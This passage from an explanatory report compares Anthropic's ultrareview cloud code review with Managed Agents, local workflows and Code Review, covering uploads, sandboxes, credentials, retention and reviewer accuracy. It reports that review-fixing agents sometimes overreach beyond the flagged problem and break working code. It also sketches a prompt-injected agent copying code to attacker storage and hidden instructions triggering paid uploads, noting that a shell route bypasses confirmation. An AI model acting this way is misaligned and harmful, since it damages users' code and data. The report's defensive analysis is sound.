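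The way cloud sessions start and stop fits this reading. If a user types a message while the machine is being set up, the system holds it until the session is ready, whereas in Managed Agents, Claude can begin before a container exists. When Anthropic reclaims the machine of an inactive cloud session, any subagents still running stop too, but the conversation history survives. Cloud sessions therefore seem to run the harness inside the machine, as in Anthropic's abandoned first design, but store the history outside it, as in the current one.

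This evidence is about ordinary cloud sessions. Ultrareview uses a special environment, and in spring a separate cloud program directed its agents, so its harness may run somewhere else. Still, if cloud sessions had simply moved onto the Managed Agents design, users shouldn't have to wait for a machine before Claude starts work.

The two products also differ in their availability on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Articles* announces a public preview of Managed Agents on Bedrock from 2 December 2026, but according to the documentation of 28 November, `/ultrareview` still ran a local review for Bedrock users. A Bedrock customer can therefore build a cloud reviewer on Managed Agents but can't run Anthropic's own. The preview is only days old, so Anthropic may not have connected the two yet.

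### Sign-in, sandboxes and cost compared

A developer who wants several agents to review code in Anthropic's cloud can run ultrareview or build something similar on Managed Agents. The second option leaves far more to the developer, who has to choose the sandbox's software and the network addresses it can reach, as Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* explains, and write the agents' instructions. In one example from Anthropic's multi-agent documentation, an "Engineering Lead" delegates to a reviewer whose entire prompt is "You are a code reviewer". A serious reviewer would need much more, including a way to check its findings.

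| | Ultrareview | Managed Agents |
| - | - | - |
| Sign-in | A claude.ai account | An API key, in Anthropic's examples |
| Price | Three free reviews on Pro, Max and Ultra plans, then typically $5 to $25 each in usage credits | Standard token rates plus $0.08 per session-hour of active runtime |
| Sandbox | A cloud session, which in the spring client code used a ready-made review environment | A fresh Linux container for each session, set up by the developer, or a sandbox on the customer's own systems |
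| Git credentials | Anthropic's servers keep them outside the virtual machine, and a proxy adds them to requests | The system uses a token to clone the repository and set up Git access, and the agent never handles it |
| Who defines the agents | Anthropic | The developer, and the agents themselves if the developer allows it |

The $0.08 matters less than it may seem. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and Anthropic charges for the tokens a model reads and writes. The hourly fee comes on top. For a session that is active for 15 minutes, the fee is:

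$0.08 × 15/60 = $0.02

A developer who gave each of 20 reviewers its own session, all active for 15 minutes, would pay 40 cents in session fees. The rest of the bill would be for tokens, which every reviewer uses to read code, run commands and read the results. A careful reviewer could easily use several dollars' worth. Using fewer agents, cheaper models or shorter inputs would therefore save more than shortening the sessions, since cutting five minutes from a session saves less than a cent.

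Anthropic doesn't charge for ultrareview this way. The price covers the whole review, with no separate charge for a cloud session's virtual machine. For scale, two cents would be 0.4% of a $5 review. Anthropic hasn't published what an ultrareview costs it to run or how much of the price is profit.

The differences in sign-in and price show that a customer who starts an ultrareview isn't buying or configuring a Managed Agents session. But /ultrareview could still run on Managed Agents underneath, because a company can use the same infrastructure for two products with separate logins and prices.

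### What "shared infrastructure" could mean

People who say that the two "share infrastructure" could mean any of three things, and the evidence is different for each.

/ultrareview and Managed Agents both run by default on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, according to its documentation for each. This is weak evidence that /ultrareview runs on Managed Agents, because two programs in the same data centre can start agents, store their work and recover from crashes in entirely different ways.

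Both products might use the same internal service to create sessions, store their logs and start sandboxes. Lesse's account of the platform team makes some overlap likely, and the way conversation histories survive in both products is consistent with it. But the harness runs inside the virtual machine, which suggests that any overlap is partial. The products could share log storage, for example, and still run the harness differently. Anthropic hasn't published enough to show which parts, if any, they share.

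No public source supports the idea that ultrareview is an agent that Anthropic defined in Managed Agents and runs through the same interface its customers use. The documentation and the client code contain evidence against it.

The dates do not rule out a connection, although they are sometimes used to argue that they do. The ultrareview code leaked on 31 March and Managed Agents launched on 8 April, but Anthropic must have been running Managed Agents before its public launch, because it could already name customers, such as Rakuten and Sentry, that had built products on it. The client code shows only where the programmer's machine sent its request. Anthropic's servers could have passed that request to the systems behind Managed Agents in March, or started doing so at any time since, without changing the command on the programmer's computer.

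For now, published facts about Managed Agents shouldn't be used to describe ultrareview. Managed Agents has faster starts, crash recovery and a limit of 25 helper threads, but ultrareview may differ on each. A developer who wants to know what happens to their code during a review should go by Anthropic's rules for cloud sessions.

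## What changes when the agents run in the cloud

Ultrareview runs many agents on Anthropic's infrastructure. A developer can also run many agents elsewhere, or a single agent on that infrastructure.

### Four ways to run the agents

| | On the developer's machine | In the cloud |
| - | - | - |
| One agent | `/code-review low`, which makes a single pass over a diff | A cloud session in which Claude fixes a failing login test and pushes the fix to GitHub |
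| Many agents | `/code-review high`, or a Claude Code workflow | Ultrareview, or the Code Review service on GitHub |

Anthropic gives the failing login test as one example of a task for a cloud session. The model itself runs remotely in all four cases.

alexop.dev's *I Rebuilt Cloudflare's AI Code Review in a 250-Line Workflow* describes a good example of a local review with many agents. The internet company Cloudflare uses its build system to run up to seven specialised AI reviewers on each proposed change, plus a coordinator that combines their findings. A developer wanted something similar on a laptop and wrote it as a Claude Code workflow, a short JavaScript program that starts agents and passes results between them.

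One agent explores the repository and decides which kinds of review make sense for it. Specialists then look for problems with security, performance and so on, other agents check what they find, and a coordinator removes duplicates and writes a single review. Much simplified, the middle of such a program looks like this:

```
await pipeline(
  ["security", "performance", "tests"],
  topic  => agent(`Look for ${topic} problems.`, { schema: FINDINGS }),
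  review => parallel(review.findings.map(finding => () =>
              agent(`Try to disprove this: ${finding.claim}`, { schema: VERDICT })))
)
```

The `pipeline` call starts a reviewer for each topic. As soon as one finishes, a separate agent tries to disprove each of its findings, even if the other reviewers are still reading.

In the developer's first version, the coordinator judged all 43 findings together and kept every one. The developer then gave each serious finding its own checker, which ran on a stronger model than the reviewers used and was told to assume the finding was wrong. By the developer's count, this removed 14 false positives, though nobody else confirmed that all 14 were false. The whole system ran on a laptop, so adversarial checking doesn't require the cloud.

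Running many agents doesn't require the cloud either. Anthropic lets a local workflow run up to 16 agents at once by default, or fewer on a machine with few processors, and a user can raise the limit to 256. The spring client code capped an ultrareview at 20 agents.

### Which advantages come from the cloud

Anthropic lists three advantages of ultrareview over a local review, and only one of them depends on where the agents run.

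"Higher signal" comes from reproducing every finding independently. Local reviews from medium effort upwards also verify their findings, if less strictly.

"Broader coverage" comes from using more agents, and so does much of the speed. Five reviewers that need four minutes each take 20 minutes one after another but about four minutes in parallel. This is also true on a laptop, as long as it can keep up with the commands the agents run.

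The "no local resource use" that Anthropic describes does come from running in the cloud. Tests and other commands run on Anthropic's machines, so they don't slow down the laptop or drain its battery. Anthropic also says the terminal stays free for other work, but local reviews have run in the background too since version 2.1.218.

The cloud may not run those commands any faster. Anthropic gives an ordinary cloud session about four virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk, which many developers' laptops can match. Anthropic warns that the machine may stop jobs that need much more memory.

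Running the review in the cloud also keeps the code under review off the user's computer, a benefit that isn't on Anthropic's list. The reviewing agents may run that code, and on a laptop it could reach personal files and logged-in accounts. In the cloud it runs on a temporary machine that has neither. This matters most when the pull request comes from a stranger.

### Which rules are specific to ultrareview

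Anthropic documents some of what follows for ultrareview itself and the rest only for cloud sessions in general:

| Property | Documented for |
| - | - |
| What a branch review uploads | Ultrareview, which follows the cloud-session rules |
| Which customers can't use it | Ultrareview |
| Payment in usage credits | Ultrareview |
| No findings from a stopped review | Ultrareview |
| Size and isolation of the virtual machine | Cloud sessions |
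| Network limits and the GitHub proxy | Cloud sessions |
| Survival after the laptop closes | Cloud sessions, with partial confirmation for ultrareview |
| What happens to idle machines | Cloud sessions |
| Shared rate limits | Cloud sessions |
| Data retention | Cloud sessions |
| Self-hosted environments | Cloud sessions |

An ultrareview is a cloud session, so the general rules for cloud sessions probably apply to it unless Anthropic says otherwise. Billing is one exception, because ordinary cloud sessions count towards a subscription's usage limits while ultrareview charges usage credits. The spring client code also started reviews in a special environment, which may have had its own settings.

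### What leaves the machine: a payments example

Suppose a developer is changing how an online shop issues refunds. The code is in a private GitHub repository, and the developer has a full copy of it on a Mac. The copy contains:

- `refunds.py`, with edits that the developer hasn't committed.
- `.env`, a settings file that Git tracks. The committed version has a dummy key for the payment company, but the developer has temporarily replaced it with a live one.
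- `notes.txt`, which quotes a customer's complaint and which Git doesn't track.
- An old branch with a file of customer records that someone once used for testing.

The developer first runs `/code-review high`. The files stay on the Mac, but Claude Code sends Anthropic the diff, any other code the agents read, and the output of their commands, because the model can only use text it receives. Claude Code encrypts all of this in transit, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

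The developer then runs `/code-review ultra` and confirms the launch. Claude Code packages and uploads the repository under Anthropic's rules for cloud sessions.

| | Local review | Cloud review of the branch |
| - | - | - |
| Edits to `refunds.py` | Sent as part of the diff | Uploaded |
| The rest of the current code | Sent only if an agent reads it | Uploaded, if Git tracks it |
| Customer records on the old branch | Sent only if an agent reads them | Uploaded |
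| Live key in `.env` | Probably sent as part of the diff | Left on the Mac |
| `notes.txt` | Sent only if an agent reads it | Left on the Mac |

The cloud review sends far more code overall, but the local review is more likely to send the live key. A local review covers uncommitted changes, including the change to `.env`, and Anthropic describes a filter for sensitive files in cloud uploads but not in local reviews.

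On macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux, this filter leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names like `.env`, `*.tfvars`, `*.pem` and `id_rsa`, and to files that a Git filter manages, such as large files in Git LFS. Claude Code lists the affected files, and the cloud session gets the committed version of each if there is one. In this example, the reviewers would see the dummy key.

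On native Windows, Claude Code has no such filter. It uploads uncommitted changes in every tracked file, whatever its name, so the live key would go to the cloud. The developer could avoid this by stashing or reverting the edit first.

Even on a Mac, the filter checks only file names, not contents. If the developer had pasted the live key into `refunds.py`, Claude Code would have uploaded it. The filter also covers only uncommitted changes, so it doesn't remove a key that someone committed by mistake years ago.

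The developer could instead commit the refund change, push it and run the review on the pull request. Whatever the developer's operating system, the sandbox would then get the code from GitHub, which doesn't have the live key.

### The virtual machine and its network

Each cloud session gets a fresh virtual machine. By default, it can reach GitHub, the registries that host software libraries, and a long list of other approved sites. A user can shorten the list, allow everything or turn network access off.

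The default list offers only limited protection against data theft because it includes every address under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage. An agent fooled by a prompt injection could in principle copy the refund code to an attacker's storage there.

Even with network access turned off, some traffic can still leave the machine. GitHub traffic takes a separate route, as does traffic to any outside tools the user has connected through Anthropic's servers. The connection to Anthropic's API also stays open because the session needs it to use the model, so data could still leave that way.

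The spring code includes a special environment, so it isn't clear whether a user's network settings apply to ultrareview. A company that forbids network access during reviews should ask Anthropic before relying on those settings.

On a laptop, the agents' commands use the laptop's network connection. The developer's permission rules limit which commands the agents may run.

### GitHub credentials

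A cloud session needs access to GitHub to clone a private repository, but the user's GitHub token never enters the virtual machine. Git uses a limited credential inside the machine, and a proxy outside it checks that credential and swaps it for the real token. Anthropic also uses the proxy to restrict what a session can do:

- The session can use GitHub's programming interface only for repositories attached to it.
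- It can't delete branches or push tags.
- It can push to any branch, unless the repository's own rules on GitHub prevent this.

An agent therefore can't steal the token, but one under an attacker's influence could still misuse the access while the session lasts. Anthropic doesn't say whether ultrareview's agents can push. A careful team would protect its main branch on GitHub either way.

When a user connects GitHub with the command `/web-setup`, Claude Code sends the token from GitHub's command-line program to Anthropic, which stores it encrypted. According to Anthropic, the user's cloud sessions can then access every repository that the token can. If the user connects through the browser instead, sessions can work only in those private repositories where someone has installed Anthropic's GitHub app.

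If the user later disconnects GitHub, Anthropic deletes its copy of the token, but the token keeps working until the user revokes it on GitHub.

### Tools, settings and company systems

A local review can use whatever the developer has installed. A cloud session starts on Ubuntu Linux with common programming languages and databases. Microsoft's .NET tools, among others, are missing, but in ordinary sessions a user can add software with a setup script. Because the machine always runs Linux, agents can't run an application that works only on macOS or Windows, though they can still read its code.

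A bigger problem for the payments team is access to its own systems. Suppose the new code refunds a customer twice when the payment company's reply arrives late. A local agent could reproduce the double refund on the team's test server, which imitates the payment company. A cloud agent can't reach that server because it is on the office network, so the agent would have to write its own imitation. If it failed to reproduce the bug with that imitation, ultrareview might drop a real and expensive bug.

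Personal settings also stay on the laptop. Ordinary cloud sessions have access to settings and instructions that the team has committed to the repository.

Until version 2.1.333, released on 30 November 2026, only Code Review followed REVIEW.md, the file with a team's review instructions. Local reviews now follow it too, according to Start Debugging's *Claude Code 2.1.333* (2026). An AI agent writes Start Debugging, but the post quotes Anthropic's release note, and a later note in Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026) mentions a fix to the same feature.

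Local reviews use the REVIEW.md on the default branch, so an edit to the file has no effect until someone merges it. Anthropic's ultrareview documentation doesn't mention REVIEW.md.

### Closed laptops, idle machines and usage limits

A local review needs the laptop to stay awake, because the harness runs there. A cloud session carries on after the developer closes the laptop, and they can check on it from a phone.

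An ultrareview can also keep running after the program that started it exits. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens to the findings if the review finishes while the developer's laptop is closed.

After a few minutes without activity, a cloud session's machine pauses with its files saved, and Anthropic may later reclaim it. When the user reopens the session, Anthropic supplies a new machine and restores the conversation. Commands and subagents that were still running are lost, as are tasks scheduled within the session. Claude is told which commands and subagents stopped, so the user can ask it to rerun or continue them.

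This is a greater risk for long conversations than for ultrareview, which normally finishes within 15 minutes and doesn't wait for the user's replies. A session waiting for a user to approve the use of a connected tool counts as inactive and can lose its machine.

Cloud sessions share Anthropic's rate limits with all other Claude use on the account, and running several sessions at once uses up the limits faster. Anthropic doesn't say whether ultrareview's agents count towards these limits.

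A local workflow uses the subscription's normal allowance, so a large review can exhaust it. If that happens, the workflow pauses and resumes after the limit resets, but only if the user is in an interactive session and the reset is less than 24 hours away. After two such waits, agents that hit the limit fail.

### Watching and stopping the agents

Developers can see much more of a local workflow than of an ultrareview. According to Anthropic, the `/workflows` command shows each agent's instructions, recent tool calls, token use and result. If the performance reviewer is wasting tokens on generated files, the developer can stop that agent and let the others continue.

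Stopping a whole workflow usually preserves the finished work. If Claude restarts the workflow in the same session, agents that had finished return their saved results. But if an agent failed or the developer stopped it individually, that agent and every agent that started after it run again. For example, if agents A, B, C and D started in that order and B failed, a restart reuses only A's result.

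The developer can use `/tasks` to view an ultrareview's details or stop it. Archiving the review's session on claude.ai also stops it. Both methods discard the findings so far. Anthropic documents no way to stop a single reviewer or read its instructions. Users also can't open a shell on a cloud session's machine, because Claude runs all the commands there.

When a review by a local workflow comes back empty, the developer can inspect the agents to see whether any of them opened `refunds.py`. This matters because workflows can lose findings without warning. In the laptop example, if a checker got no response because the model was overloaded, the program silently dropped the finding that the checker was examining.

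### Why a person has to start an ultrareview

Claude can start a local review when a developer asks for one in ordinary language, and a scheduled task can run one overnight. Anthropic says that a scheduled task never launches the cloud review, `/code-review ultra`, and in an interactive session the developer has to type the command and confirm it.

Anthropic doesn't say why Claude can't start an ultrareview freely, but the reasons probably include charges and uploads. An ultrareview can cost money beyond the subscription, and a branch review uploads the repository. If Claude could start one freely, a hidden instruction in someone else's code might trigger both the charge and the upload.

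This protection doesn't stop Claude from running the script form through its shell tool. A developer can add a permission rule that blocks `claude ultrareview`.

### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic applies the same data policies to cloud sessions as to local use of Claude Code, according to its *Data usage* page as it stood in May 2026. How long it keeps the data depends on the account:

| Account | Retention period |
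| - | - |
| Pro or Max, if the user allows training on their data | 5 years |
| Pro or Max, if the user doesn't | 30 days |
| Team, Enterprise or API | 30 days as standard |

Anthropic doesn't train models on the code of customers in the last row unless they opt in.

The 30-day period can be misleading for commercial customers. Anthropic says in its privacy guidance that it automatically deletes API data within 30 days but retains coding sessions "in the product" for services that let customers continue them. A team that wants a cloud session gone should delete it rather than wait for it to expire.

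Stopping an ultrareview archives its session, which only removes it from the main list. A developer who stops a review after noticing the customer records in the upload still has to delete the session to remove them. Deletion is permanent. For Pro and Max users, Anthropic clears deleted conversations from its storage systems within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*.

Local reviews leave records too. Anthropic receives the text the agents read and keeps it for the periods in the table. Claude Code also saves an unencrypted transcript on the laptop, for 30 days by default. If an agent printed the live payment key, the transcript would contain it.

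For some companies, local sessions leave a longer record than cloud sessions. Anthropic's Compliance API gives an organisation access to records of its staff's work with Claude. The API stores transcripts of local sessions for six years by default, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic left out Claude Code on the web when it extended the API to Claude Code, according to *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. A compliance team may therefore have a record of the local refund review but not of the cloud one.

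### Who can't run an ultrareview

The exclusions mostly affect organisations with strict rules about data:

- **Zero data retention.** Under this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after answering a request. A cloud session has to store them so that the user can return to it.
- **HIPAA configuration.** These organisations can't use cloud sessions at all.
- **Customer-managed encryption keys.** These organisations can't start cloud sessions either.
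- **Other model providers.** Developers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry don't sign in with the claude.ai account that a cloud session needs.

All of them can still run a local review.

Anthropic's *Zero data retention* warns that an organisation's zero data retention arrangement doesn't cover a developer who signs in with a personal account. A developer could therefore sign in to their own Max subscription, run an ultrareview and upload the company's whole repository without that protection. A company that relies on the arrangement needs to control which accounts its developers use.

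Ordinary cloud sessions also require Enterprise users to have a suitable seat, and an organisation that assigns custom roles can withhold permission to start them.

### Running cloud sessions on a company's own machines

Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* describes a public beta that also lets Team and Enterprise customers run cloud sessions on their own infrastructure. The customer installs a program called a runner inside its network. The runner requests waiting sessions from Anthropic, clones the code and starts Claude Code. Anthropic never opens a connection into the customer's network.

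With self-hosting, the repository copy and any files Claude creates stay on the company's machines. The conversation, any code Claude reads and the results of its commands still go to Anthropic, which also stores the transcript. This is true even if the company uses the model through Amazon or Google. Self-hosting therefore doesn't satisfy a zero-data-retention policy, and organisations with that policy or the HIPAA configuration can't use it.

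Anthropic doesn't say whether ultrareview can be self-hosted. It lists sessions from the browser, the apps, the terminal and scheduled tasks as compatible and says Code Review isn't yet, but it doesn't mention ultrareview. The ultrareview documentation says reviews run on Anthropic's infrastructure, so a team should assume for now that self-hosting isn't available.

If the payments team wants many reviewers inside its own network, it could instead start an ordinary self-hosted session and ask Claude to run a workflow like the one from the laptop example. Those agents could reach the test server and try to reproduce the double refund, but the team itself would have to design the reviewers and the checking.

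## What AI reviewers have found in daily use

There seem to be no published figures for ultrareview alone. Anthropic promises "higher signal" and "broader coverage" than a local review but doesn't quantify either. There are also few first-hand reports. Li (2026), who writes a newsletter about Python tools, came to like the command, apparently because it checks each finding, and suggests it might be "the most underrated code review tool of 2026". This is only one user's opinion, and users can't see the bugs that a reviewer misses.

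To judge a reviewer, we need to know its precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, and its recall, the share of real bugs that it reports. If a change contains ten bugs and a reviewer reports five problems, four of them real, its precision is 4/5, or 80%, and its recall is 4/10, or 40%.

A team can estimate precision by checking the findings it receives. Recall is much harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real change. The team learns about a missed bug only when something breaks or another reviewer spots it.

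The best evidence from daily use is about tools and processes related to ultrareview: Anthropic's Code Review service, the Claude Code team's own review process, and local Claude reviews that one developer logged.

### Anthropic's figures for Code Review

Anthropic had used Code Review internally for months before it announced the service in March 2026. According to Anthropic, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The number of findings depended heavily on the size of the change:

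| | Under 50 changed lines | Over 1,000 changed lines |
| - | - | - |
| Pull requests with at least one finding | 31% | 84% |
| Average number of findings | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The averages must include pull requests with no findings, because the average for small pull requests is 0.5, which is below 1. Small pull requests with findings therefore averaged about 1.6 findings each (0.5 ÷ 0.31), and large ones averaged about 8.9 (7.5 ÷ 0.84).

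Large changes had more findings in total but fewer per line. Small changes had more than one finding per 100 changed lines, and large ones had fewer than 0.75. We can't tell why from these figures. Large changes may contain more repetitive code, which has fewer bugs, or the agents may miss more when they have more to read.

The rise from 16% to 54% is weak evidence about bugs because Anthropic presumably counts the comments that Code Review itself posts. Code Review found something in 31% of small pull requests and 84% of large ones, so its own comments could account for the whole rise.

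Anthropic also says that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This would mean very high precision if engineers checked every finding, but they may not have. If the agents report 1,000 problems and engineers mark eight as incorrect, the rate is 0.8% whether the engineers confirmed the other 992 or fixed 400 and ignored 592. Anthropic doesn't say how many findings engineers ignored. A finding can also be correct but too minor to matter.

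None of these figures measures recall. *Claude Code Catches 99%+ of Bugs, Engineers Just Sanity-Check* (gu-log, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as writing that month that Claude's review "finds 99%+ of the bugs" and that an engineer then checks for anything obvious it missed. To support that figure, the team would need a count of the bugs that both Claude and the engineers missed. The figure is also hard to reconcile with a test on 90 changes to the web framework Django. *Claude jako recenzent kódu propustil 45 % chybných změn* (Česák, 2026) reports that a Claude reviewer at high effort passed 45% of the faulty changes in that test.

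Anthropic charges for Code Review by the token, so larger changes cost more. At the March average of $15 to $25 for a 20-minute review, a team with 200 pull requests a month would pay about $3,000 to $5,000. Administrators can set a monthly cap and choose which repositories to include.

### A bug next to the change

Anthropic illustrated the March figures with two problems that Code Review had caught. One was the one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication. Code Review rated it critical, and the engineer fixed it before the merge.

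The other came from TrueNAS, an open-source operating system for storage servers. Its developers were reorganising the encryption code for ZFS, the file system TrueNAS uses, when Code Review found an older bug in adjacent code. A type mismatch was silently wiping the stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised.

Anthropic doesn't show the code, but a few lines of invented Python can show how such a bug works:

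```
cache = {"7": "secret-key"}     # disk numbers stored as text
disks = [7]                     # disk numbers arriving as numbers
cache = {d: key for d, key in cache.items() if d in disks}
print(cache)                    # prints {}
```

The third line should remove the keys of disks that no longer exist. Python treats the text "7" and the number 7 as different values, so the program finds no match and removes every key without reporting an error.

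Someone reading only the changed lines would have had no reason to look there. *Claude Code Review*, an assessment by the software consultancy Redwerk, counts finding such bugs as one of the service's strengths, because it labels them as pre-existing and doesn't attribute them to the change. Redwerk says the service also flags documentation that a change has made outdated.

Anthropic chose both examples, so they can't tell us how often Code Review finds bugs this serious.

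### How far these figures apply to ultrareview

Code Review and ultrareview have a similar design, but they may check suspected bugs differently. Anthropic says a verification step in Code Review compares them with "actual code behavior". The promise that ultrareview reproduces every finding is stricter, if taken literally.

The leaked client code suggests that Code Review and ultrareview are related, but Anthropic hasn't said that they use the same agents, instructions or checks. Applying Code Review's results to ultrareview is therefore an inference. It is reasonable for precision, because both services filter out suspected bugs that fail a check. It is riskier for recall, because a stricter check may discard more real bugs and a different number of agents may find more or fewer of them.

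The March figures are also nine months old, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since then. The figures came from code written by Anthropic's engineers, which may differ from other companies' code.

Qodo, which sells a competing reviewer, benchmarked its product against Code Review in March. It tested its standard version and an experimental one with an extra layer of agents, and found that both had the same precision as Claude. Qodo still declared its own product the winner, presumably because of better recall. That advantage is weak evidence because Qodo had an interest in winning. The tie on precision is more believable because Qodo had nothing to gain from reporting it.

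### How the Claude Code team reviews its own code

The Claude Code team published a much fuller account in October 2026. Agents had increased the amount of code to review. In Anthropic's main repository, daily changes rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Wang and two colleagues describe similar pressure in Claude Code's separate repository.

A typical change goes through these steps:

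1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent then reviews the diff in a fresh context.
2. When the pull request opens, automatic checks run on several platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents, called verifiers, vote on each finding, and only the findings that survive the vote go on the pull request.
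4. A separate review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.
5. A classifier, which sorts changes by risk, decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody.
6. A merge queue applies the change to the latest version of the main code and runs the checks again.
7. The team puts the change behind a flag, a switch that can turn it off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, and then it reaches customers in stages.

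The deleted stock check in the inventory program shows why the team uses several layers. Tests that try only ordinary orders would pass in steps 1 and 2, but the reviewing agents might catch the fault. If they missed it and the classifier rated the two-line deletion as low risk, nobody would have to approve the change. The fault could then appear when an employee ordered more bolts than the warehouse had, and the team could turn off the flag.

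Some changes always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval can't replace it. According to paddo's summary of the post, these include changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the build system.

The team wants at most one person, who can be the author, involved in most pull requests. It tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for someone. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because faster reviews don't help if people spend the time saved fixing what went wrong.

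One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight. This can happen because every fix is new code, and the next review may find something to fix in it. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

InfoQ highlights another problem from the team's account: a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code instead of the change. Reviewing existing code also led to the discovery of the TrueNAS bug, but in an old codebase, agents could find faults near almost any change, and the developer might have to deal with all of them before merging two new lines.

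The team also turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer. It adopts a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the change raises the reviewer's score on these tests. This is the closest the team comes to measuring recall, since it knows which bug the reviewer should have found in each case. The tests can't include bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

### Why the fall in reverts is hard to explain

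The reverted share of the team's pull requests fell by more than 40% between June and September, while merges more than doubled. This doesn't necessarily mean that fewer faulty changes got through. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 5% of them. If the number of merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the reverts would be:

June: 1,000 × 5% = 50

September: 2,000 × 3% = 60

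Each change would be less likely to need a revert, but there would be ten more reverts in total. The real total may have risen or fallen, because Anthropic gives both figures only as "more than" a certain number.

The lower share can't be attributed to the reviewers alone, because every other step in the process could also catch bugs. Anthropic's models also improved over those months, so the code may have contained fewer bugs before review.

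The number also depends on whether the team responds to a bug by reverting the change, turning off the flag or merging a correction. If engineers used flags more often in September than in June, the share of reverts would fall even if the number of bugs stayed the same.

The size of pull requests matters too. If agents split work that used to be one pull request into three, and only one of the three has a fault, the share of pull requests reverted drops to a third of what it was. Timing could also make the later figure look better than it should, because Anthropic published it on 15 October, when users had had only a few weeks to run into bugs from September.

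A fairer test would randomly assign some changes to the whole process and others to the same process without the AI reviewers. Few companies would want to release the changes that skipped AI review. A safer version would run the AI reviewers on every change but, for some changes, hide their findings until the other checks had finished. The team could then count the bugs that only the AI reviewers had found.

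### A second company's model on the same changes

In October, the developer paddo objected that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. If Claude misses a certain kind of bug, five Claude reviewers may all miss it, and having them vote won't catch it.

In paddo's process, a model from another company (OpenAI's Codex, Grok or Google's Gemini) reviews the code after Claude. Claude then checks the second model's findings and discards any it judges wrong. Paddo went through the logs from 20 September to 27 October and found 597 reviews by a second model. In 51 cases, Claude had already reviewed the same change.

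| Second-model reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed | Number |
| - | - |
| All | 51 |
| Found at least one bug that Claude then accepted as real | 45 |
| Found at least one serious bug | 29 |

The 29 reviews found 44 serious bugs in only about ten different changes. About one in four of the second models' findings were wrong. The figure for Code Review was under 1%, but its findings had passed a verification step before engineers saw them, and the second models' findings had not.

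Some of the bugs were serious by any standard. In one, the program counted a refund twice after the payment company Stripe failed to respond in time. Codex and Grok each found this independently. In another, a user could read other people's files by disguising the slashes in a file path. In illustrative Python:

```
path = "..%2Fbob%2Fletter.txt"
"../" in path      # False, so a simple check lets it through
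unquote(path)      # "../bob/letter.txt"
```

In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder", so a careful program rejects it. `%2F` is the web's code for a slash. A program that checks for `../` before decoding the path misses `..%2F`, then opens a file in Bob's folder.

Paddo calls the figures "a signal, not a benchmark" and lists several weaknesses. Claude did its reviews at medium effort. The code had sometimes changed by the time the second model saw it, so a few of the bugs were in lines that Claude had never read. A small model extracted the counts from the logs, and paddo only spot-checked them.

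A single large pull request also accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found serious bugs. Without it, 17 of at most 39 second-model reviews (at least 44%) found serious bugs, though these reviews cover only about nine changes.

Using Claude as the judge could have distorted the results in either direction. It may have accepted plausible reports of bugs that weren't real. It may also have rejected real bugs for the same reason it missed them the first time, in which case the second models did better than the logs show.

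The main gap is that paddo didn't have Claude review the same changes a second time. A second review will probably find something new even if the reviewer is the same. To show that a different company's model helps more than another Claude review, someone would have to run both on the same changes.

Paddo has some related evidence from trials in which models redo past code changes and their results are graded using the tests from the original fixes. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction in four runs, each at a different effort level, while Claude Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. On another change, every company's model failed. These results suggest that a model's mistakes repeat across runs, but finding bugs is a different task from writing code.

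Another comparison suggests that different reviewers find different things. Understanding Data's *AI Code Review* credits Addy Osmani, who co-wrote the October post with Wang, with a comparison of four AI reviewers that flagged 617 places in the code between them. Of those places, 93.4% were flagged by only one of the four. But false alarms would also produce little overlap, since reviewers that flagged lines at random would rarely agree. Without knowing how many of the 617 were real bugs, we can't tell how much a team gains from adding reviewers.

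None of paddo's Claude reviews was an ultrareview, which uses more agents than a medium review and might have found some of the 44 bugs. If Claude has a blind spot for the others, extra Claude agents wouldn't find them.

### When agents fix and approve the code

On 23 November, Anthropic began offering customers a process similar to the one its own team uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes a service in which Claude reviews pull requests, fixes them and approves those that a team's policy allows. Code Review, one part of the service, is now generally available. The parts that look after pull requests and approve them are in beta.

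In March, Anthropic said that approving a pull request was "still a human call". Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* that a team can now hand over some of those approvals, although Anthropic warns that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

A developer can try much of this with a single command, `/ship`. It opens a pull request, runs `/code-review` and fixes the findings Claude judges valid. It then monitors the pull request for up to seven days and deals with failed checks and comments. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, treats ultrareview as a separate option and advises extra care with it.

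The same command offers a way to follow paddo's advice. A developer can type `/ship +name` to include comments from another company's review bot. Claude still judges the comments, as in paddo's process, by checking each one against the code before acting on it.

When an agent fixes a real problem automatically, it can damage working code. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes tests in which one agent wrote a change, Claude's code review commented on it and another agent made the fixes. In one test, Claude Opus reorganised part of Ansible, a tool for managing servers, and scored 16 out of 17. The review then found a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code.

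Imbue gave these findings to a Claude Sonnet agent to fix. Some versions of the comments contained the reviewer's full reasoning, at more than 6,000 characters, and others only a summary of under 1,000. Imbue found that more detail made it easier for the agent to go beyond the problem in the comment. It calls this "overreach" and says it was common when a fix broke something that had worked.

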